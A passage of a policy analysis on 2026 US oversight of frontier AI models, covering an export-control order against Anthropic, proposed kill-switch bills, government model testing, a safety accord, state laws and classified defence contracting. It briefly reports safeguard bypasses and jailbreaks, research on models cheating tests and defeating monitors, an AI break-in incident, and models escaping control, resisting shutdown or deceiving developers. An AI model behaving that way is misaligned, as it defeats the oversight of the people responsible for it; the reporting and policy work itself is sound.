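FOIA still applies to export controls, but another section, 4820(h), greatly limits what it can make public. Officials must withhold licence decisions and information obtained through licence applications and other operations under the act, unless the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest. They cannot use the clause to withhold information from Congress. A committee with jurisdiction can get the information if its chair or ranking minority member asks, though members generally may not publish confidential material unless the full committee decides to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the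 House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July about policy made through private letters to individual companies. Under this clause, he can ask for the June file without Republican support.

The confidentiality clause restricts officials but not companies. The order became public through Anthropic, which described it within hours, and Bloomberg, which published the text on 16 June. Until then, even specialists had to guess at the legal basis. Two days later, House members wrote to Commerce to ask about the action and its authority. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), still relied on public accounts and conversations with experts to describe what the department had done.

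### How strong the security case was

The government had good reason to worry about Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who fully removed them would have those abilities for the price of a subscription. Officials had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or take the model down.

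Anthropic argued that the bypass led to nothing dangerous. By its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from the previous year. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

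The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated, although Anthropic ran the tests and chose the outside reader. The evidence is weaker on what might have come next. A small bypass can lead to a larger one, and officials who had just learned of this one could reasonably have wanted a pause while someone checked. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government has published neither CAISI's assessment nor the NSA's, so outsiders can't tell whether the two conflicted.

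Export law was also an odd remedy. If anyone could get past the safeguards, American criminals could do so as easily as foreign spies, but a licence requirement for foreigners doesn't restrict Americans. The order stopped both groups only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a ban on foreign employees could also have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

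### Whether voluntary review has become licensing

Critics with different politics concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without a statute that gives them this power. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries about how officials could use the same power in secret. For instance, they could give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee.

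Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, had predicted that the June executive order would produce an involuntary approval system. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, that events had proved him right and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Rozenshtein made a similar but more legal complaint. He thought the authority for the Anthropic order was at least plausible on its face, but objected that officials had acted without a standard, on disputed facts, and during a separate fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. He wanted Congress to decide when the government may switch a model off, and by what process.

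A licence is ordinarily permission that the law requires someone to get before acting. For 18 days, Anthropic needed such permission to serve foreigners. No one has reported that OpenAI ever needed it, so in OpenAI's case the claim depends on whether the company felt free to refuse.

There are good reasons to doubt that it did. OpenAI had watched a rival lose its best model two weeks earlier. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. When Representative Ami Bera asked in July whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. His reply came close to a threat, because it raised what companies might face for avoiding a route he described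 as voluntary.

Labs also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government testers may catch a flaw before criminals do, and a cleared model is easier to sell to banks and agencies. Reddy concedes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a lab could also bet that officials won't escalate, though he thinks this unlikely after June. All of these events happened before officials finished the voluntary framework, so they show what the government was willing to do outside it but little about how the framework has worked.

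The best test of whether review is voluntary would be for a lab to release a Mythos-level model without it. If nothing happened to the lab, the review would be voluntary in practice. Anthropic's case comes close but doesn't settle the question, because the company refused to withdraw a model already on sale and had not refused a review. According to one source close to Anthropic, officials knew about the launch in advance and did not object. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* cites a source who says they had approved it. If so, their approval protected the company for only three days.

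Without a refusal, the best evidence would be the messages between officials and OpenAI before 26 June. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about government pressure on speech, the Supreme Court asked whether an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse action. The wording, the official's powers and how the recipient took the message all matter. An email asking for a few days to finish a test would look like cooperation, unless it also mentioned export controls.

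Without the government's threshold or test results, outsiders also can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. According to Rozenshtein, officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, while the official who spoke to Axios said that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

The terms for lifting the restrictions are another clue. A demand that Anthropic fix the bypass is easy to explain as a safety measure, but Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to new models, dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The company describes these as a mix of earlier work and its own new proposals. According to the German broadcaster DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate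 with the government. The two accounts are compatible, and neither shows which promises Anthropic would have made if its models had been online.

On this evidence, "licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government treated the two most capable new models in June. It is less certain that a lasting system exists, because licensing systems normally have criteria that applicants can try to meet.

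### Two bills that would replace the private letter

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House on 23 July would give the government an explicit power to stop a model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), days after news of the Hugging Face break-in.

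| | Letter of 12 June | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| Grounds | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident | An incident that has already happened, such as a model escaping control or resisting shutdown |
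| Disclosure | None required | Congress gets each order within 3 days; the public gets final orders, with redactions | A report to Congress, with no deadline; the company tells users where practicable |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | None |
| Court review | Claims that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers | Constitutional claims at any time; otherwise only after a final order | Appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |

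The FRONTIER Act would have helped Anthropic in June more than it would have helped the public. The company could have asked for a hearing within 10 days of the order and had a decision within 30 days of asking. Officials would have had to show the company the information they relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. But the shutdown lasted only 18 days, so a 45-day provisional order could have covered all of it. Commerce would not have had to publish such an order, and no court could have heard an ordinary challenge to it.

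Anthropic's main defence might also have been less useful under the bill. When officials assess the risk, they must leave out information that is publicly accessible from sources other than AI models of this general type. Showing that eight other models could write the same exploit would not trigger that exclusion, although Anthropic could still argue that the help was already publicly available.

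The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed in any other way. This clause is aimed at actions like the one in June, but whether it applies depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same and argue that the clause doesn't apply.

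The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a different danger, models that misbehave on their own, so Amazon's test, in which people got past the safeguards and nobody was hurt, would probably not have counted as an incident. The bill does not rule out the use of other powers, so Commerce could still have sent the same letter. Its reporting rules are also weaker, since it does not require the government to publish an order and it exempts from FOIA the non-public information that companies submit. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and its request would be denied by default if officials did not act within five days.

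Neither bill was close to becoming law when Congress returned from its summer break. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language in it on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act appears to have had a floor vote by early December. Both will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless they are enacted first.

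## Government tests, company audits and what outsiders can see

CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards, so the centre could have settled part of the June dispute. But officials had already told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and three days before the Commerce Department restricted it.

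### How the centre got its access

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST.

In May 2026 the centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX. These let the government test models before and after release and do related research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* also reported that the two older agreements had been renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan.

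Government testers can get much more access than paying customers. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the centre's British counterpart, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and models with no guardrails. Anthropic gave researchers from both governments access to Claude at several stages of development and let them examine one of its classifiers for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Much of this became public because the companies chose to write about it. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI welcomed their blog posts.

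The centre first reported on American models in 2024, when it and the British institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. After it became CAISI, it wrote mostly about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that the Chinese developer's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI evaluated a newer DeepSeek model in April 2026.

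The June instruction paused CAISI's public reports while officials carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction, and his office later refused to release the review framework. CAISI could keep testing and share its results within the government. Some officials thought the order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group. The Commerce Department declined to answer when Axios asked about the centre's lack of a role in the order.

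### Whether publication has resumed

The centre has published at least five documents since the June instruction. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese open-weight model |
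| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, with the British institute | Chinese model, then about to become open-weight |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities | Chinese open-weight model |
| October | Practices for handling incidents, with two other agencies | Voluntary guidance |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | Open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

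Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comment on how testers should measure it. Outsiders can therefore influence the centre's methods even though they can't see how it applies them to American models.

None of the five assesses a particular American model, but NIST's list of the centre's news includes no such assessment from the year before the pause either. The pause may therefore have mattered less for reports the centre was already producing than for those it might have written under the May agreements.

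The centre publishes the most about open-weight models, which anyone can already download and examine, because it needs no agreement with their developers and has few confidences to keep. When it tests an unreleased American model, it has to protect the company's trade secrets and, since June, take account of other officials' views about what the public should see.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a published test can reveal. The testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

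The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers noted that the network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route in.

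A university lab could repeat the assessment's ExploitBench test of Kimi K3, since both the benchmark and the model's weights are public. It could not repeat the tests of the American models, because the testers ran those with their safeguards off and customers can't do that. The assessment's text also groups the American models together, without naming the two that completed the network attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Their names would have helped anyone asking whether officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike in June.

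NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes more information about older American models. It rates the Chinese model's general abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its hacking abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Readers can learn something about the American models from these comparisons, but only once those models are several months old.

Publication also lets others compare results. Twelve days after CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests of the same model. In those tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, so readers have reason to want a second opinion, which CAISI's findings provide.

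No equivalent check exists for the government's reviews of American models. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said of the whole framework in August that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". There is a security reason to withhold the classified benchmark, but CAISI's stated mission is to lead unclassified evaluations. Classification rules don't require officials to withhold those, so doing so is a choice, although a company's trade secrets may justify withholding part of an evaluation.

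### Who decides what the centre publishes

Trump signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI was renamed CAISSI, but its job changed little. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of American and foreign systems, but publishing the results is not among them.

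The change in who runs the centre matters more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account fits the October report.

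The centre was already weak. It fired one director within days of hiring him in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. Supporters of the move think working closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Critics fear officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

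The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and Lutnick could always overrule it. But until this year, the people testing models worked in a different part of government from the people negotiating early access to them. If the centre's senior staff report to Cairncross, his office will influence the rules, the choice of trusted partners, the tests and the decision to publish the results. A finding that the framework had let a dangerous model through would embarrass his office, which would therefore have a reason not to publish it.

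### What Britain's institute publishes

The British institute is also a government body that relies on voluntary access, but it has published far more about American models. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Its first trends report found that testers could still jailbreak every one.

In July 2026 alone, UK AISI published work on models that cheat in tests and on attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally, a subject those companies would have good reason to keep private. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

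On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Working without human help, both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and, unlike in the Kimi K3 test, had not planted a way in. It reported that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

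It also disclosed that the task was made easier because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more initial access than the testers intended. Disclosing the error lets readers discount the result, which they could not do if they were told only whether the models passed or failed.

Other researchers would still need the simulated network and versions of the models with their safeguards off to repeat the experiment. The report contains a result they can debate and enough detail to judge its limits, but they have to trust the institute for the rest. The usual reasons for keeping test contents secret apply to the network and the attack details.

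The findings supported OpenAI's own decision to rate both models "Critical", its highest level of hacking risk. The report is therefore weak evidence of what the institute would publish if a company objected. A published finding that a developer had underrated its model's risk would be stronger evidence.

In Washington, the government is more likely than the companies to be the obstacle to publishing test results, although the American agreements could contain stricter terms. Access alone does not explain the difference between the two governments, since Microsoft has agreements with both institutes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with both for years. The British reports also show that companies allow some results on their models to be published.

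### A secret nuclear test with a public summary

Some test material has to stay secret. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic to find out whether Claude could help someone build one. The government interprets the Atomic Energy Act as making information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it. An AI company therefore can't publish a realistic test on the subject with its answers.

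Anthropic described the project in August 2025 in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The agency's experts tested Claude and gave Anthropic a set of indicators for telling worrying questions from harmless ones. Anthropic used them to build a classifier that monitors conversations with Claude for nuclear questions. In tests on artificial conversations, it flagged 94.8% of the questions about weapons and none of the harmless ones. Anthropic put the classifier's overall accuracy at about 96%.

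So the public knew who was involved, what the classifier was for and how well it did in Anthropic's tests, but not what the indicators were. Anyone can check part of the result by asking Claude about reactors or cancer treatment and seeing whether it refuses. The more important part is how many dangerous questions get through, which hardly anyone can check because it requires knowing which questions are dangerous.

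Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a more basic objection when she spoke to Wired in 2025. She argued that a model that has never seen sensitive nuclear data will do badly on the agency's questions, whether the questions are good or bad. A reassuring result might therefore reflect the model's ignorance and reveal little about the quality of the test. The agency could partly answer her without revealing any physics by letting cleared experts from outside the project review the questions and publish a judgement on whether they were hard enough. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar problem in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in encryption but withheld their methods.

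### The Hugging Face investigations

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, outsiders wanted to know what an unreleased OpenAI model had done and whether the company's account was complete. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI had invited the other two, both non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, to take part. The investigation drew on about 1,300 transcripts, step-by-step records of what AI agents did.

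This went further than a company's own post-mortem because outsiders had read the raw records of a model OpenAI had not released and published their account under their own names. Other developers could look for the same behaviour in their own systems, and other researchers could compare OpenAI's account with the outsiders' account.

Even careful reviewers are limited when their access depends on a company's invitation. The company can decline to invite reviewers next time. Reviewers can't compel it to hand over a missing record, as a court could, and may not know that a record is missing. How much 1,300 transcripts can establish depends on how many there were in total and who selected them. Researchers who weren't invited can't rerun the analysis without the transcripts, so they can question the reasoning but can't check the evidence behind it.

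In October NIST, NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices the government would like companies to follow after such incidents. The agencies recommend that companies work with independent outside auditors and evaluators, keep evidence, notify the government and share information publicly. They define a control incident broadly, as any significant action an AI agent takes without instruction that gets round its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also cover near misses. Companies would have to reveal a great deal under that definition, but all ten practices are voluntary.

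### The September accord

Voluntary promises are also the basis of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Its text is public, unlike the review framework's, because Trump posted both pages online, including the signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

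The accord had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety; engage an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for technical controls |
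| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; try to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December and convenes its board committee a month later will meet every deadline, but the committee may have little from the auditor to discuss.

The larger gap is how little "independent" requires. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, and the published commitments do not prevent an auditor from selling the same company other services. Financial auditing had this problem too. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors. AI auditing has no such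 body, and the field is young enough that a few large clients could make up most of an auditor's income.

There is also no commitment to publish the auditor's findings. The auditor reports to the board committee, so a bad report could stay inside the company. Shareholders in a listed company can at least read the auditor's opinion on its accounts. An equivalent for AI safety could be a short, non-technical public statement of what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show it and whether the controls worked.

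The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and its text leaves open turning the measures into law. According to ABC News, his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force that negotiated the deadlines. His office may understand the threats better than most, but it has little tradition of telling the public when a partner has failed to meet its commitments.

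### What state laws require

Three states have turned some of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to use outside evaluators, but they must disclose if they did not.

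New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to require such audits. Companies that have signed the accord will therefore have about a year of voluntary audits before Illinois makes them compulsory.

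New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York's is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is still a small sum for companies of this size.

California defines an incident much more narrowly than the federal guidance does. Its definition covers physical injuries from stolen weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. A company following the voluntary federal guidance would therefore report events that California's binding law may not require it to disclose.

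The public may not see the incident reports that companies must file. These reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. Companies can also black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A developer could plausibly use the national security exception to leave out what it learned from a classified federal test, though the public would at least know that something was missing.

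### Whom the public wants to do the testing

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. When asked who should carry out AI safety tests and evaluations, 72% chose independent experts, more than chose the government or companies.

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults about AI. It found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

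The wording of the question may matter a good deal. When Pew asked 3,605 US adults in March 2025 whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 44% expressed trust and 47% distrust. Some people may trust "the United States" more than "the government", though attitudes could also have changed after Trump took office. Republicans were more trusting than Democrats in this later survey.

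All three surveys predate the events of 2026, and regulating AI is different from testing it. The Gallup question is more relevant, but "independent experts" could mean a university lab that publishes everything or a firm hired by a developer and reporting only to that developer's board. The survey does not show whether people would accept the second kind.

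## Classified defence contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The rules for secret work for the US military are public, unlike the framework for reviewing frontier models. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) turned an older manual into a regulation, 32 CFR part 117. The regulation covers classified information that contractors receive from the government or develop themselves.

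### How a company gets classified work

A company can't apply for its own clearance. An agency that wants to give it classified work, or another company that already has clearance, must sponsor it, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. The sponsor can do this while companies are still competing for the contract.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets the Pentagon's contractors, then decides whether the company may hold classified information. This approval is called a facility clearance, although it covers the organisation as well as its buildings. The company must identify a senior manager who is responsible for security and appoint US citizens to run its security and insider-threat programmes. These people and any other key managers DCSA names need background checks. DCSA took 18 months to vet Anthropic before clearing it at the Top Secret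 level.

DCSA also checks who controls the company. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, the test is whether a foreign interest could direct the company's affairs in a way that might expose secrets or harm its work on the contract. A company that fails the test can often still get a clearance by limiting the foreign owner's role, for instance by giving the owner's votes to American proxies.

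Each employee on a classified project must have a personal security clearance, a need to know and a signed non-disclosure agreement with no end date. Only US citizens can get a full clearance, which may prevent many of an AI lab's researchers from working on these projects.

The Pentagon attaches DD Form 254 to each classified contract. Officials use it to specify the clearance level the work requires, the kinds of classified information the company will handle, where it may keep that information and which classification guides it must follow. They also name the office that must approve any public statement about the work. A main contractor fills in another DD Form 254 for each subcontractor that needs access to classified information.

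After that, the company inspects itself at least once a year, the senior manager certifies the result, and DCSA conducts its own reviews. Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials* warns that the agency intends to hold those managers responsible for failures. The inspectors check whether the company protects the secrets, not whether the project is legal, works or is worth the money.

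For its most sensitive projects, the Pentagon can set up a special access programme. Officials must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules would not protect it. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance can't see the material unless they are on an approved list. The Pentagon can also have the programme's own security staff carry out inspections instead of DCSA. Some of these programmes are unacknowledged, meaning that their existence is classified, which makes them deep secrets for almost everyone.

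### Who can see a classified contract

| Who | What they can see | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company managers and staff | What their own work requires | The board can formally exclude directors from classified material |
| Congress's armed services committees and defence spending subcommittees | Yearly reports on special access programmes and 30 days' notice of new ones | For "waived" programmes, officials may brief only the chair and senior minority member of each, eight people in all |
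| Defense Contract Audit Agency | Costs and prices | Its auditors need clearance and a place on the programme's list |
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all the department's records | The secretary can stop an audit on security grounds, but must explain this to Congress |
| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Agency records and many contractors' cost records | Its staff need the same clearances, and some intelligence records are off limits |

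An employee who sees something wrong can report it to the inspector general or a congressional committee, with some legal protection against retaliation, but cannot take it to a newspaper.

These limits could weaken the September accord between the White House and AI companies. Under the accord, independent board members are supposed to make sure that companies fix safety problems. A director or outside auditor without a clearance can't examine a classified deployment.

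### The A-12 and the limits of courts

In 1988 the US Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for its carriers. It ran the project as a special access programme. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the aircraft was on track. Weeks later, the companies told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the contract's price ceiling by more than they could absorb. A Navy inquiry that autumn found that the people running the programme had been too optimistic in what they told their superiors. In January 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract, declared the companies in default and demanded back about $1.35 billion that it had paid for work it never accepted.

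The companies sued. Their main defence was that the government already knew how to build stealth aircraft from its work on the Air Force's F-117 fighter and B-2 bomber, and had failed to share the knowledge they needed. To test this, a court would have had to establish what the Air Force knew. Some military secrets came out when lawyers began questioning witnesses. The acting Air Force secretary then invoked the state secrets privilege, and the trial judge concluded that nobody could safely litigate the question.

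The trial court first awarded the companies $1.2 billion, but an appeals court reversed the award. The lower courts later held that the companies had defaulted. That ruling would have let the government recover its money, even though its secrecy had blocked the companies' defence.

In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that result. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a court can't fairly hear a claim while refusing to hear a plausible defence to it. When secrecy makes the defence impossible to try, the court should leave the parties where they were when they filed suit. So the government could not recover the $1.35 billion and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion. In Scalia's view, both sides had accepted this risk when they signed a contract about secret technology. The justices left the lower courts to decide whether the defence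 was plausible enough for this rule to apply. The parties settled in 2014. General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, each gave the Navy about $200 million in aircraft or shipbuilding credits.

The decision prevents the government from winning a contract case by classifying the other side's defence. But it leaves the money with whoever holds it when the dispute begins, so a contractor that has been paid in advance keeps the payments, while one that expects payment on delivery may get nothing.

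After 23 years of litigation, no court had established whether the Air Force's knowledge would have saved the aircraft. If the companies were right, secrecy between two parts of the military helped ruin the project, and Congress would have had good reason to change how special access programmes share information. The courts could divide the losses but could not tell legislators or taxpayers what had gone wrong, and they heard the case only because two large companies had money at stake.

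### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The dispute over Claude was easier to try because it depended largely on contract terms, emails and social media posts. Much of the record comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. In March 2025 the Pentagon got Claude Gov, which can analyse Top Secret documents and has fewer restrictions than the public version. Its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted Anthropic its facility clearance while such restrictions were in place, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

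That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, might collect much more than anyone intended and so break privacy laws by accident. It also believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

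On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording, or he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to buy and the other that the military needed it.

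Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A month later, the government's lawyer conceded in court that this announcement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". By then it had led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with worries about being associated with the company.

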